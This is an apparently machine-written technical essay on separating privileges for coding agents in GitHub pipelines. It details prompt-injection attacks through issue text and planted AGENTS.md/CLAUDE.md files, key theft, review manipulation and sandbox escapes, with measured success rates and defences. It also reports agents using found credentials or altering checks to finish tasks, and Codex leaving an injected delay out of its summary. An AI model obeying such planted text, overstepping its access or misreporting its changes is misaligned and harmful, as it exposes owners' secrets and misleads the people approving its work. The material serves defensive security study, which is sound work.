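# Privilege separation for coding agents: keeping untrusted code away from signing, merging, pipeline changes and deployment

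## Coding agents, delivery pipelines and the idea of separating privileges

Privilege separation divides software into a part that handles untrusted input and has no special privileges, and a much smaller part that holds the privileges and acts only on narrow requests. The technique comes from operating systems, where programmers use it for internet-facing services. Developers now apply it to coding agents, which are language models that read files, run commands and edit code with little or no supervision of each step. A coding agent working on a public project reads text and runs code that anyone may have written, and the project's owners often let the same agent accept or release changes.

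A separated design uses two environments. On the reading side, the agent reads and runs untrusted repository content and has no valuable credentials. The privileged side can accept changes, alter the release pipeline, sign, publish and deploy. The hand-over between them may be as small as a label on a bug report or as large as a source code patch.

### The path of one change

Suppose a stranger finds a bug in an open-source library that reads dates. The library's files and their history are stored in a repository on GitHub, a hosting service. The stranger opens an issue, a public report that anyone can read and answer. A person or a coding agent then writes a fix on a branch (a parallel line of the project's history) or in a fork (a separate copy of the repository, which an outsider can make without the owners' permission). They submit the fix as a pull request, which GitHub's *About pull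 requests* defines as a proposal to merge code changes from one branch into another. Reviewers comment on it line by line and automated checks test it. Once the reviewers approve and the required checks pass, a maintainer merges it.

Those checks run first in the pipeline, the automated process that builds, tests, publishes and deploys software when a repository changes. GitHub's pipeline product is GitHub Actions. A workflow is a file in the repository that tells the pipeline what to run, on which event and with which permissions. Opening an issue or a pull request can be such an event. GitHub explains that a workflow contains one or more jobs, each job is a series of steps, and each job runs on its own runner, normally a freshly created virtual machine. Steps in the same job share that machine's files and environment, whereas separate jobs exchange data by uploading and downloading files.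 A job is therefore the smallest isolated part of a pipeline unless the owners add isolation within it, so the reading side and the privileged side each need at least one job of their own.

Jobs also need credentials. At the start of every job, GitHub creates a token that lets the job act only on its own repository. The token expires when the job ends and lasts at most six hours on GitHub's own machines. The workflow file sets what the token may do, such as read the code or write to issues, and GitHub makes it read-only by default for pull requests from forks. For anything beyond the repository, such as a cloud account or a package index, the owners store a secret, which is a password, key or token kept for the pipeline's use. A workflow can read a secret only if its file names that secret, according to GitHub's *Secrets*, and GitHub withholds secrets other than the job's token from runs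 that a fork triggers. That protection does not cover workflows started by a new issue, which run in the project's own repository with whatever secrets the workflow file names, even when a stranger wrote the issue.

To save time, many pipelines keep a build cache of files, such as downloaded dependencies, that later runs reuse. GitHub states in *Dependency caching* that runs share caches according to their branch or tag, regardless of workflow or job. A run restores cached files exactly as it finds them, so GitHub tells developers to treat those files as untrusted input and gives runs triggered by low-trust events read-only access to the default branch's caches. GitHub also warns that anyone who can read the repository can open a pull request and see what the cache contains.

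After the merge, the fix is part of the default branch, the line of history from which the project makes its releases. Another workflow builds the source into an artifact, the file that users install. The pipeline signs the artifact with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. The pipeline then publishes the artifact to a registry, the public index from which other developers' tools download packages. If the software also runs as an online service, a last job deploys it to the servers. For these final steps, some projects replace stored keys with an identity token, a short-lived credential that proves which workflow is running. The job can exchange this token for access to other systems.

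Coding agents now work at nearly every point on this path. In *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions*, Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026) describe agents that sort issues, review pull requests, modify code, debug tests and help with releases. They collected 13,392 workflows that use AI-assisted actions, which are reusable components that a workflow can call. Of the 1,033 such actions they could analyse, they classed 160 as agentic, meaning that the model can do things like edit files, run shell commands or post comments. They classed another 572 as plainer uses of a language model, which typically only return text. They used a language model to help classify the actions, so the counts are approximate.

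### Four privileges

Four powers along this path are worth keeping away from an agent that reads strangers' text.

- Merging is the power to make a proposed change part of the branch from which the project builds its releases. Whoever holds it can plant a backdoor in the official source, and every later build will include it.
- Pipeline modification is the power to edit the workflow files, and so to decide which commands run, on which events and with which permissions. An attacker who holds it can add a step that reads the project's secrets, or remove the check that would have stopped a bad release.
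- Signing is the power to use the project's private key, or an identity token that stands in for it, to vouch for an artifact. With it an attacker can pass off a malicious file as the project's own, and the users' signature checks will accept it.
- Deployment is the power to put an artifact into use, either by publishing it to a registry or by installing it on live servers. It lets an attacker run code on other people's machines within minutes, next to their data and credentials.

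The four privileges are not fully independent. GitHub describes a workflow that deploys merged pull requests to production as an ordinary use of its product, and in a project with that workflow, anyone who can merge can also deploy. Anyone who can modify the pipeline can gain the other three privileges, because the workflow files control when the pipeline signs and deploys.

### Why a refusal is not an access control

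A language model receives the owners' instructions, the source files and the stranger's issue as one run of text, and nothing in that text reliably makes the model treat one part as instructions and another as data. An attacker can exploit this through prompt injection, which means placing text in material an agent reads so that the agent treats it as instructions. GitHub's *Under the hood*, a 2026 account of how the company runs agents in its pipelines, describes the likely result when an agent has a command shell. The agent can search configuration files, keys and logs for credentials, then upload them or hide them in a public comment.

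Wang and colleagues give an example adapted from an issue-labelling workflow in OpenAI's own repository for its Codex agent. One job puts the title and body of each new issue into the agent's prompt and asks for suitable labels. A second job takes the agent's answer and applies the labels. The issue's author can therefore try to steer the agent, and also to shape its answer so that the second job, an ordinary script with no model in it, does something its owners did not intend. A persuasive paragraph may be enough for this, whereas older attacks on pipelines needed text that a command interpreter would accept as valid code.

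Developers train models to refuse such instructions, and the models often do, but a refusal is not an access control. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 tutorial, requires a system to check every access to every object for authority and to have a foolproof way to identify the source of each request. A refusal depends on the model that has just read the attacker's text, so text that sways the model also defeats the check. An instruction to ask for approval before merging has the same weakness, since the model has to choose to follow it.

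Saltzer and Schroeder note that careful design can make accidental bypass of a mistake-preventing mechanism as rare as one likes, but that a mechanism people can bypass deliberately has little value as protection against a systematic attack. They also discuss the "work factor", the effort needed to defeat a mechanism compared with the attacker's resources. One can calculate the work factor of a four-letter password, which has 456,976 possibilities, but not that of a model's refusal, because nobody can list the texts that might overcome it. Training a model to refuse is still worthwhile because it lowers the rate at which injections succeed, but it doesn't limit what a successful injection can do.

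### Least privilege and the second key

The same tutorial lists eight design principles, and two of them underlie most of what follows. Least privilege means that every program and every user should work with only the privileges the job requires. Saltzer and Schroeder's two main reasons are that this limits the damage when a program goes wrong and leaves fewer programs to audit when someone suspects misuse of a privilege.

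Separation of privilege is the rule that a lock with two keys is more robust than a lock with one. "The Protection of Information in Computer Systems" credits it to an observation by Roger Needham in 1973. Different programs, organisations or people can hold the keys, so that no single accident, deception or breach of trust can open the lock. The paper's examples are the bank safe-deposit box and the nuclear weapon that fires only when two people give the correct command.

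"Separation of privilege" and "privilege separation" are easy to confuse. The first, a principle from 1975, requires two keys for one action, while the second, a later term, means dividing a program into a part with authority and a part without. A good pipeline for coding agents needs both. Moving the agent into an environment without credentials applies least privilege. Requiring a person to approve a deployment adds a second key. On GitHub, owners can attach secrets to a deployment environment such as "production", and if that environment requires approval, a job receives the secrets only after a designated reviewer agrees.

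Least common mechanism, a less famous principle on the list, applies to the build cache. Saltzer and Schroeder advise designers to minimise the mechanisms that users share, because each one is a potential path for information between them. A cache that a low-trust job can fill and a release job later restores is such a path, and it can bypass an otherwise careful separation of privileges.

### How OpenSSH divided itself

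The best-documented early split of this kind is in OpenSSH, the free program that many administrators use to log in to remote machines. Its server must parse data from anyone who connects, before it knows who they are. It also needs the machine's highest privileges throughout a session, for example to prove the server's identity or to open a terminal for the user. A programming error in the parsing code could therefore let a stranger take full control of the machine.

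*Preventing Privilege Escalation* (Provos, Friedl and Honeyman, 2003) describes the remedy. For each connection, the server starts a privileged process, the monitor, which starts an unprivileged child. The child gives up its rights, takes on an otherwise unused user identity and confines itself to an empty directory where it cannot create files. It then handles all the network traffic. To request a privileged operation, it sends the monitor a message containing a length, a request number and the necessary data.

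The monitor keeps a short table of requests and changes which ones are permitted as the login proceeds. At first, the child can request only the parameters of a key exchange and a signature. After the exchange, it can only check whether a user name is valid, and after that it can submit passwords or other proofs of identity. Some requests work only once. If the child makes a request that the table does not allow at that moment, the monitor shuts down, which ends the attacker's connection without affecting anyone else.

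Two details of the design are relevant to anyone separating privileges for agents. First, the child never receives the server's private key. It submits a value, and the monitor returns a signature. Second, after a user logs in, a new process with that user's rights replaces the child. The monitor passes the old child's state to the new process, which unpacks it. Because the monitor does not interpret that state, corrupt data in it cannot harm the monitor.

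To separate privileges in OpenSSH, Provos and colleagues changed about 950 of its 44,000 existing lines, or 2%, and added about 3,000. Afterwards, 67.7% of the code ran without privilege, counting outside libraries; for OpenSSH's own code, the share was 75%. They found no significant slowdown, which they explained by noting that the two processes never exchange large amounts of data. On a laptop of the time, an uncompressed login took 0.774 seconds instead of 0.767, and a 10-megabyte transfer took 1.994 seconds instead of 1.989.

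They estimated from the line counts that two thirds of future programming errors would no longer lead to extra privileges. This "back of the envelope analysis", as they call it, assumes that errors are spread fairly evenly through the code. Real flaws provide stronger evidence. The split would have limited the damage from several serious errors in earlier versions, including one in zlib, an outside compression library, that no inspection of OpenSSH's own code could have found. It also limited the damage from flaws that were unknown when it was built. OpenSSH later made privilege separation mandatory.

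A compromised child process could still open network connections from inside the machine, and the paper suggested using a further confinement tool to address this. The child could also send malformed requests to try to find an error in the monitor, so the paper advised auditing the interface carefully, and the design kept the number of valid requests small.

### What carries over to agents

Much of this applies directly to coding agents. The part that handles untrusted input should hold no keys. When an operation requires a key, it should ask the privileged part to perform that operation. The privileged part should accept only requests on a short list, and it should avoid interpreting data it only has to pass along. GitHub's system for running agents in pipelines has a similar design. The agent runs in a container without secrets, and even the credential for the language model is kept in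 a separate proxy. The agent can read from GitHub but can only queue its changes. After it exits, fixed checks decide which kinds of change may go through and how many.

Privilege separation works least well for a coding agent's main product, which is code. OpenSSH's monitor can answer requests definitively, such as whether a password matches. The privileged side of a coding agent can check that a patch is well formed, touches only permitted files and is under a certain size. But neither these checks nor a table of allowed requests can establish what the patch will do when the pipeline builds it or a user runs it. If the privileged side runs a malicious patch while holding credentials, the attacker has crossed the privilege boundary through a permitted request.

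The part of a coding agent that reads untrusted text is also harder to confine than OpenSSH's unprivileged child process, which could work from an empty directory. GitHub points out that coding work needs broad access to compilers, interpreters, scripts and the state of the repository, and it treats the conflict between that access and security as a trade-off. Provos and colleagues guarded against programming errors, which someone can find and repair one by one. An agent, however, falls to prompt injection while reading and acting on text as its owners intend, and there may be no single faulty line to repair.

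Privilege separation is likely to delay a software project more than it delays OpenSSH, where the effect is negligible. OpenSSH's monitor responds instantly, but the privileged side of a software project often has to wait for a person to read a patch.

### What the split has to withstand

The first threat Wang and colleagues describe is an outsider who, like any member of the public, can open issues, submit pull requests and post comments. This attacker cannot push (write changes directly to the project's repository) or change workflow files, repository settings, protected branches or secrets. They assume that GitHub, the runners' infrastructure, the model's provider and the maintainers' accounts are sound.

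This attacker has limited access, but a pull request can contain source code, tests that the pipeline will run, a changed list of dependencies, and an agent instruction file, such as AGENTS.md, which an agent loads as guidance from the project's owners. Getting the agent to read all this is often easy. Of the 1,033 actions that Wang and colleagues analysed, only 21 explicitly controlled who may invoke them, although workflow authors can add such a condition separately. The study leaves out cache poisoning and sandbox escapes. A privilege split has to cover both, because an attacker could use either to get from the reading side to the privileged side.

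The second threat is that an agent with a legitimate task may exceed it without any attacker being involved, for instance by using a credential it found or by altering a check that kept it from finishing. GitHub reported in 2026 that agents use a surprisingly wide range of tricks to complete their tasks, and its design assumes that an agent will try to read and write things it should not. Screening issues and pull requests for hostile text does not help here, because the agent's instructions came from the project's own staff. Withholding the credential works against both threats, because it does not depend on why the agent tries to use it.

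## How text in a repository takes control of the agent that reads it

A stranger's text can reach a coding agent in a pipeline through an issue or pull request, or through an agent instruction file. The model receives the issue or pull request as material to sort or review, but it receives the instruction file as guidance from the project's owners, even if a stranger wrote the file and nobody has merged it. *GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) tested both routes on nine models. Six refused every injected order in the text of an issue or pull request, but seven obeyed the same kind of order in an instruction file.

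### Text in issues and pull requests

On the first route, the stranger's text becomes part of the agent's prompt, as in the issue-labelling workflow from OpenAI's Codex repository. If the agent follows an instruction in that text, the attacker can use whatever the agent can reach on the runner.

In April 2026 the security engineer Aonan Guan, working with researchers from Johns Hopkins University, disclosed an attack of this kind that he named "Comment and Control". It worked against Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's Copilot Agent, according to SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*. The attacker placed hostile text in pull request titles, issue bodies and comments. The attacker needed no server to receive the stolen keys because they came back through GitHub itself, according to Techzine's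 *AI agents on GitHub leak API keys via prompt injection*. Google's agent posted the API key for its own model on a public issue page.

GitHub had added an environment filter, a secret scanner and a network firewall as extra run-time defences for its agent. Guan got past all three, according to the copy of his post on ThreatCluster. A firewall can do little to stop a leak through GitHub, because the agent needs access to GitHub to do its work. In these attacks, the boundary between the agent and a credential on the same machine failed.

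Wang and colleagues measured how many projects leave this route open. Their program traces a stranger's text from the event that carries it, through the workflow file, into an agent's prompt, and on into any later script that uses the agent's answer. It found such a path in 881 of the 13,392 workflows they collected from 10,792 repositories. In 362 of those, a check on who may start the agent blocked the path. The researchers reviewed the other 519 by hand and judged 496 exploitable. Of these, 343 had not been reported before, and 153 were already public but still unfixed.

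Untrusted text entered through issue titles and bodies in 429 of the 496 workflows. In 103 workflows the text could steer an agent that had its own tools, and in 419 a later script used the model's output without checking it (26 workflows had both faults).

Owners had added an effective check to the workflow file in only 56 of the 881 workflows, while 335 benefited from one built into the action they used. Built-in checks offer limited protection overall because only 21 of the actions in the study have one, but their effect seems large. Anthropic's claude-code-action, which has a built-in check, is called by 5,212 workflows and accounts for 13 of the confirmed cases, whereas GitHub's ai-inference, which has none, is called by 795 and accounts for 393. The two actions do different work, so the check may not explain the whole gap.

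The 496 cases are workflows without an adequate barrier, and the figure does not measure how often an attack on them would succeed. Under their own threat model, Wang and colleagues counted a workflow as exploitable if an outsider's text could reach the prompt or the later script without an effective check. They did not count a prompt instruction to ignore injections as a check. They acknowledge that some of the paths may be hard to exploit in practice, for instance if a secret is unavailable or a repository has its own policies. Maintainers' reactions give the findings some outside support. The researchers formally reported 85 of the new cases and received 26 responses, and maintainers accepted or fixed 24 cases.

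The count also omits some real cases. The researchers sampled 400 alerts that only rival tools had raised and found 13 real cases that their own program had missed. The program's list of untrusted sources covers the text of issues, pull requests and comments, branch names, and commit messages, but not instruction files.

### Instruction files on an unmerged branch

Agents load instruction files such as AGENTS.md, CLAUDE.md and GEMINI.md before they start work. To review a pull request, the pipeline runs a checkout step, which copies the repository, as it would look after the merge, onto the runner. If a stranger's pull request adds or changes an instruction file, that version is on the disk when the agent starts. The harness, which is the program that runs the model and gives it tools, loads the file as guidance from the repository's owners before the agent looks at the proposed change.

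Isbarov and colleagues attribute the fault to the harness. A model can refuse an order in a pull request description, but once the harness has loaded a stranger's file as guidance, the model cannot tell it from one the owners wrote. Anthropic's action even tells the model to "always read and follow" the file. A vendor cannot simply remove this trust, because an instruction file that the agent could ignore would be useless to the owners.

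Running workflows under GitHub's `pull_request` event is an older precaution that gives only partial protection. GitHub withholds stored secrets from runs that a fork triggers under this event, but not under `pull_request_target`. Security guides therefore recommend `pull_request`, so that a stranger's code never runs with high privilege. But an agent that reviews the change has high privilege itself, and a text file can steer it without any of the stranger's code running. Isbarov and colleagues found that an attacker could still corrupt the review and steal the job's token under `pull_request`, although GitHub by default makes that token read-only for forks. Only the theft of Google's model key required `pull_request_target`. Owners who want automatic review of outside contributions have a reason to choose `pull_request_target`, since the agent can't run without a model key and `pull_request`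 withholds stored secrets from forks.

Attackers have tried this route on real projects. According to dyb's *TrapDoor*, the security firm Socket disclosed a campaign called TrapDoor on 24 May 2026. The blog post *The interpreter we forgot to sandbox* recounts that the attackers spread malicious packages and opened pull requests that added agent instruction files to LangChain, LlamaIndex and other AI projects. They wrote the instructions in invisible characters, which an agent would read but a person looking at the file would not have seen.

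### Tests in live pipelines

Isbarov and colleagues attacked real pipelines. For each run, their framework creates a new public repository on GitHub, installs a workflow, submits the hostile issue or pull request and waits for the workflow to finish. It then checks the result through GitHub's interface and deletes the repository. They tested eleven named attacks against five workflows built on agents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Cline, and ran each combination of attack, workflow and model five times.

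They took the workflows from the vendors' published examples and changed only Google's, switching it to the riskier event so that the workflow would have its model key on pull requests from forks. Google documents that option with a security warning. All the tests assume that an outsider's contribution starts the agent without a maintainer's approval.

Some of the attacks steal a credential, and others make a reviewing agent overlook a security flaw. One makes the agent list the owner's private repositories, and another runs up the owner's bill for the model. Of the 23 combinations of attack and workflow, 15 succeeded against at least one model. Every provider's agent was vulnerable to at least one attack that the researchers rated as high severity.

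| Model | Attacks that succeeded through issue or pull request text | Attacks that succeeded through an instruction file |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
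| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |

The table leaves out the billing attack, which succeeded on all four agents, and the tests of Cline with GPT-4o mini. In one of those tests, text in an issue led the agent to publish a list of the owner's private repositories. Cline's workflow let anyone who could comment on an issue start the agent.

Paired tests show that where an order appears affects whether a model obeys it. The researchers put an order to reveal Google's model key into the text of a pull request, and all three Gemini models refused it in every run. When they moved the same order into the instruction file GEMINI.md, all three obeyed it in every run. Across the seven models that obeyed orders in instruction files, 10 of 14 comparisons had the order succeed in the instruction file but fail in the pull request text.

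An attacker can manipulate the review without a credential or a command by opening a pull request that adds a security module with a subtle flaw. In an instruction file in the same pull request, the attacker tells the reviewer that another team handles flaws of that type. Claude followed this instruction and reported only unrelated issues, but it found the flaw when the file was absent.

Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 were the newest Anthropic and OpenAI models in the test, and both resisted the two instruction-file attacks. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, the most capable Google model in the test, obeyed both. Isbarov and colleagues do not infer a trend from two attacks per model, and they did not isolate why Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 resisted. In July 2026 the AI Now Institute got three later models, Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, to run an attacker's program through ordinary project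 documentation, according to The Hacker News' *Top AI Agents Built to Catch Malicious Code Can Be Tricked* (2026).

The researchers also rebuilt two of the Claude Code attacks for GitLab and Hugging Face. When placed in CLAUDE.md, each attack succeeded in all five runs on each platform, including GitHub. When placed in pull request text, both failed every time on GitHub and GitLab, but on Hugging Face the token theft succeeded in all five runs and the attack on the review in one. The researchers suspect that the Hugging Face agent gives a contributor's text the same standing as the owners' guidance, but they did not test this. They wrote the GitLab and Hugging Face workflows themselves, so the results do not cover GitLab's own agent product.

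### Why simulated tests missed real attacks

Researchers usually measure prompt injection in simulators, where a program imitates the agent's tools and returns made-up results. Isbarov and colleagues tested 69 combinations of attack, model and task in live pipelines and compared the results with those from three simulators, AgentDojo, InjecAgent and ToolEmu. The attack worked in 14 of the live tests. AgentDojo classed 10 of those 14 as safe and predicted success for 8 of the 55 that failed. InjecAgent and ToolEmu both missed all 14.

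The simulators gave wrong results because they do not model the runner. GitHub's standard checkout step leaves the job's token in a file on the runner's disk unless the owners turn this off. On a real runner, an agent that follows an instruction to look there finds a working token. The simulator has no token to find, so it records the attack as a failure. Simulators also lack the runner's sandbox and network limits, so they can predict success for attacks that those limits would stop.

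The overall rate of agreement with the live results obscures all this. InjecAgent and ToolEmu matched the live results 79.7% of the time, compared with 73.9% for AgentDojo, because most attacks fail and both simulators predicted failure every time. Isbarov and colleagues point out that none of the three simulators was designed for pipelines, and a simulator that included the runner's state would do better.

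Live testing also exposed a false alarm. A language model had suggested an attack through the pipeline's error logs, and it worked in all five runs when the researchers submitted it from the repository owner's account. The attack never started from a stranger's fork, because the workflow checks a field before it runs and GitHub leaves that field empty in that case. Wang and colleagues' count could include similar false alarms, since they relied on analysis of the workflow files and manual review.

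### What five runs can show

On GitHub, every combination of attack and model either succeeded in all five runs or failed in all five. Such consistent results could mean that the attacks depend on exact wording. To check, the researchers had a language model write ten paraphrases of each of two attacks for each route, and tried them on Claude Sonnet 4.5. All paraphrases in instruction files succeeded, and all those in pull request text failed.

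Five runs still leave wide margins of error. Isbarov and colleagues calculate 95% Wilson intervals, a standard way to estimate a proportion from few trials. Five failures out of five are compatible with a success rate as high as 43.4% per attempt, and five successes with a rate as low as 56.6%. Five failed attempts therefore don't show that a boundary holds, although a single success is enough to prove that it can fail.

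Suppose an attack works in one attempt out of ten, and attempts are independent. Five attempts in a row would all fail 59% of the time, which would make the model look resistant. An attacker who opened twenty pull requests would succeed at least once 88% of the time, and a stranger needs only a free account to open them. The attacker can also change the wording between attempts, and the owners may change the model.

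For this reason the owners should design the reading side as if an attacker already controlled it. They can still reduce the number of incidents by choosing a model that resists injected instructions well. Whichever model they choose, the agent should have access only to what they can safely lose, and the privileged side should treat everything the agent hands over as if the attacker had written it.

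### What the countermeasures achieved

Isbarov and colleagues then tested the nine attacks that arrive by pull request against defences that owners can set in the workflow. They also counted how many of five harmless review tasks the agent still completed, to measure how much the defences disrupted normal work.

| Defence | Attacks that still succeeded | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 of 9 | 5 of 5 |
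| Checkout step does not leave the job's token on disk | 6 of 9 | 5 of 5 |
| Agent has fewer tools, with no general command shell | 5 of 9 | 4 of 5 |
| Workflow deletes Markdown files before the agent starts | 3 of 9 | 4 of 5 |
| Agent runs only for authors on a trusted list | 0 of 9 | 4 of 5 |
| Agent may only advise, and cannot merge | 9 of 9 | 4 of 5 |
| Cheap combination: token off disk, fewer tools, no Markdown files | 2 of 9 | 4 of 5 |
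| Full combination: the cheap one plus the trusted list | 0 of 9 | 3 of 5 |

Adding one line to the workflow file, `persist-credentials: false`, keeps the token off the disk. This had no drawbacks in these tests, and Isbarov and colleagues recommend it for every repository, with or without an agent. The setting does not protect the model key, which the Gemini harness holds in its own memory.

The cheap combination is their baseline for projects that accept outside contributions. It leaves two attacks possible. One corrupts the review through pull request text. The other is the billing attack, which restricting tools cannot stop because the model has to read the text before it can refuse. On Claude Opus 4.7, a maximum-length hostile pull request cost the owner $1.11 when the agent complied and $0.32 when it refused.

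The trusted list in the table blocks all nine attacks because they all come from strangers, whom it refuses to serve. It would not stop a hostile instruction file that someone had already merged. The full combination blocks no more of these attacks than the trusted list alone and prevents one more harmless task, so any advantage it has must be against attacks outside this set. With only five harmless tasks, the figures for how much harmless work each defense prevents are also coarse.

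Removing the agent's power to merge left all nine attacks working. It stops the agent from merging a bad change by itself, which is useful, but it doesn't protect the review. An attack on the review succeeds when the agent fails to mention a flaw, which involves no privileged action that a permission could block. The agent's verdict then passes to the privileged side in the hand-over. If a maintainer merges the change because the agent reported no flaws, the attacker has used the maintainer's authority to get it merged.

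GitHub can hold an outsider's workflow run until a maintainer approves it. None of these attacks can start without that approval, but once the maintainer approves the run, the agent is as exposed as before. The protection therefore depends on what the maintainer notices in the pull request.

Deleting Markdown files doesn't remove everything an agent may load from a repository. The Gemini harness also loads custom commands from another type of file, and Anthropic's action supports custom tools written in Python and TypeScript. A Markdown filter would miss these files, though Isbarov and colleagues did not test them as routes for an attack. The vendors decide which files an agent trusts, and the list grew during the study. Rules that protect such files on the main branch don't help either, because the agent loads the copy on the stranger's branch before anyone merges it.

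### Instruction files that no pull request contains

An instruction file can also reach the agent from outside the project. In October 2026 the security company Forever Security described one it had found in a customer's Downloads folder, where a website can save a file without the user's consent. An agent started in that folder may load the file as guidance. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* reports that in Forever Security's tests, OpenAI's Codex ran the attacker's program in more than 90% of attempts, most of which used a harmless stand-in for the malware. Claude Code was harder to fool, but with a different file it redirected its own traffic, including the user's login token, to the attacker's server about half the time.

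The company sells software that monitors agents, and it has not published the number of attempts behind these percentages. It argues that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch, because an agent that obeys the instruction file in its folder is working as designed. It advises keeping agents out of the Downloads folder and reading any unfamiliar instruction file, including one in a newly copied repository, before an agent does.

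A build can also create the file. NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes a test in which a malicious dependency wrote an AGENTS.md file while Codex was preparing a project, with the agent's internet access switched off. Codex then added a delay to the program it was editing. No filter on pull requests would have caught this, because the file did not exist until the build ran. NVIDIA recommends pinning every dependency to an exact version and watching for unexpected changes to instruction files. OpenAI replied that the attack adds no significant risk beyond that of a compromised dependency, which can already run code on the machine. That is a fair description of the danger to the machine, but in NVIDIA's test Codex also left the delay out of its pull request summary, which misled the person who had to approve the patch.

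## The sandbox that reads and runs untrusted code

The sandbox has to let the agent build and test code that a stranger may have written, without exposing anything valuable. Its designers can limit which processes the agent shares a machine with, which files it can reach, where it can connect, which credentials it can use, and how long its changes last.

In March 2026, GitHub published a detailed design for such a sandbox in GitHub Agentic Workflows, its system for running agents inside GitHub Actions jobs. Other vendors make different choices. OpenAI's Codex runs cloud tasks in a container that receives secrets only during setup, according to OpenAI's *Cloud environments*. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's cloud sessions run in a virtual machine and reach GitHub through a proxy that holds the real credentials. Both products also run on a developer's own machine, where the operating system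 restricts them, as described in OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* and Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*.

| | GitHub Agentic Workflows | Codex cloud | Claude Code cloud | Local sandboxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation | Container in the runner's virtual machine | Container | Virtual machine | Operating-system limits on commands |
| Agent's default network access | Listed domains | None | Package registries and other listed domains | None (Codex); user approves each new domain (Claude Code) |
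| Credentials | In separate containers | In the container during setup only | In proxies outside the machine | Claude Code's commands can read the user's key files by default |
| Lifetime | One job | Saved state lasts up to 12 hours | Machine pauses when idle and is later reclaimed | The developer's own disk |

### Processes, containers and virtual machines

GitHub runs the agent in a container to keep it away from the job's other programs if it is hijacked. A container has its own view of files and the network but shares the host's kernel, the core of the operating system. Three trusted containers run beside the agent's: a firewall, a proxy for requests to the language model, and a gateway that starts the agent's tools. Each tool server runs in its own container and uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to outside programs.

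GitHub's *Security Architecture* states that these boundaries should hold even if an attacker runs arbitrary code in the agent's container. A flaw in the kernel, the container software, the firewall or the gateway could break them. An attacker who escaped the container would reach the runner's virtual machine, where the trusted containers keep the model key and the tools' credentials. The attacker would still lack permission to write to the repository, because GitHub gives that permission to separate jobs that start after the agent exits.

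On a developer's machine, Codex and Claude Code use the Seatbelt sandbox on macOS and the bubblewrap sandbox on Linux. Claude Code's sandbox covers shell commands and every process they start. Anthropic notes that Claude Code's file tools, MCP servers and hooks (commands that the harness runs automatically at set points) run directly on the host. If the sandbox cannot start, Claude Code by default shows a warning and runs commands without it, but administrators can make it stop instead.

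Putting one sandbox inside another can also fail. Codex's Linux sandbox needs kernel features that a Docker container may block. In that case, OpenAI advises switching off Codex's sandbox and relying on the container. OpenAI warns that a malicious project can then steal anything in the container, including Codex's credentials, and recommends this setup only for trusted repositories.

Sandboxes also have flaws. Zero Day Initiative's *(0Day) OpenAI Codex Sandbox Escape Vulnerability* (April 2026) describes how malicious JavaScript in a repository could escape the Codex sandbox and run with the user's rights. OpenAI reproduced the behaviour but ruled it out of scope for its bug bounty and said the flaw was not in the default product. The advisory lists no fix.

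### Files

In the March 2026 design, GitHub mounted the virtual machine's whole file system read-only inside the agent's container and covered selected paths with empty directories. It then confined the agent to that view with chroot, an operating-system call that makes a chosen directory look like the root of the disk. The agent could run the project's installed compilers and other tools but could not alter them or see the original contents of the covered paths. Installing second copies of the tools in the container would have duplicated the runner's setup and forced the owners to open the firewall to more download sites.

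GitHub's current documentation describes a looser version. It mounts only some system directories, all read-only, and makes the home and temporary directories writable. Many tools keep settings and caches in the home directory, so making it writable probably allows more of them to work. The writable directories also let a hostile build leave files that later steps of the same job might pick up, which is another reason to keep credentials in a separate job.

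In Claude Code's local sandbox, commands can write only inside the project, which stops them from planting code in the user's shell start-up files. But they can read almost everything on the computer, including SSH keys and cloud credentials, unless the user adds those paths to a deny list. Tools such as npm and Terraform may fail because they write outside the project, and the user then has to allow writes to specific directories.

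Even inside the project, some files are dangerous to change. Codex keeps the `.git`, `.codex` and `.agents` directories read-only because git and Codex act on the files in them.

### Network

GitHub puts the agent on a private network whose only exit is the firewall. The firewall sends web traffic through a proxy that checks each destination against a list of domains from the workflow file. Before launching the agent, the setup process drops its permission to change the network rules. Owners can list single domains or predefined groups, such as the sites that Python packages come from. In strict mode, GitHub rejects workflows that use wildcard domains.

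Codex's cloud default is stricter. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* explains that setup scripts have full internet access, but the agent then works offline unless the owner changes the setting. An offline agent cannot send a stolen file to an attacker's server or read a malicious web page. It also cannot install a dependency it later finds it needs, or run a test that calls an outside service.

A list of allowed domains leaves gaps, because a permitted site may accept uploads as well as downloads. Claude Code's local proxy checks only the host name and does not decrypt the traffic, so it cannot distinguish uploads from downloads. A proxy that inspects requests can be more selective. For example, the policy in an NVIDIA sandbox example allows the agent to read from GitHub's API but blocks writes. A rule like this could have stopped the "Comment and Control" attacks from publishing stolen keys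 on GitHub, provided the agent had no other way to post them there.

In Claude Code's cloud sessions, requests to GitHub, MCP connectors and services for which the owner has stored a key take separate routes by design, so tightening the domain list does not block them. An attacker who controls a domain can also change its address after a check has approved it, which is called DNS rebinding. Codex refuses names that resolve to private addresses, but OpenAI describes this check as best-effort and recommends lower-level network controls when hostile DNS is a concern.

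### Credentials

Anthropic warns that any sandbox with network access can leak whatever the agent can read. Designers should therefore assume that an attacker can steal a repository token kept inside the container. The security company BeyondTrust reported such an exposure in Codex. An attacker can steal a token without using the model, because any program running in the container may be able to read the same files and environment variables. OpenAI tells developers who host their own agent environments that agent-generated code can read the environment's key. That key can only connect an environment, and OpenAI advises keeping all other credentials outside it, in a broker that adds them to approved requests.

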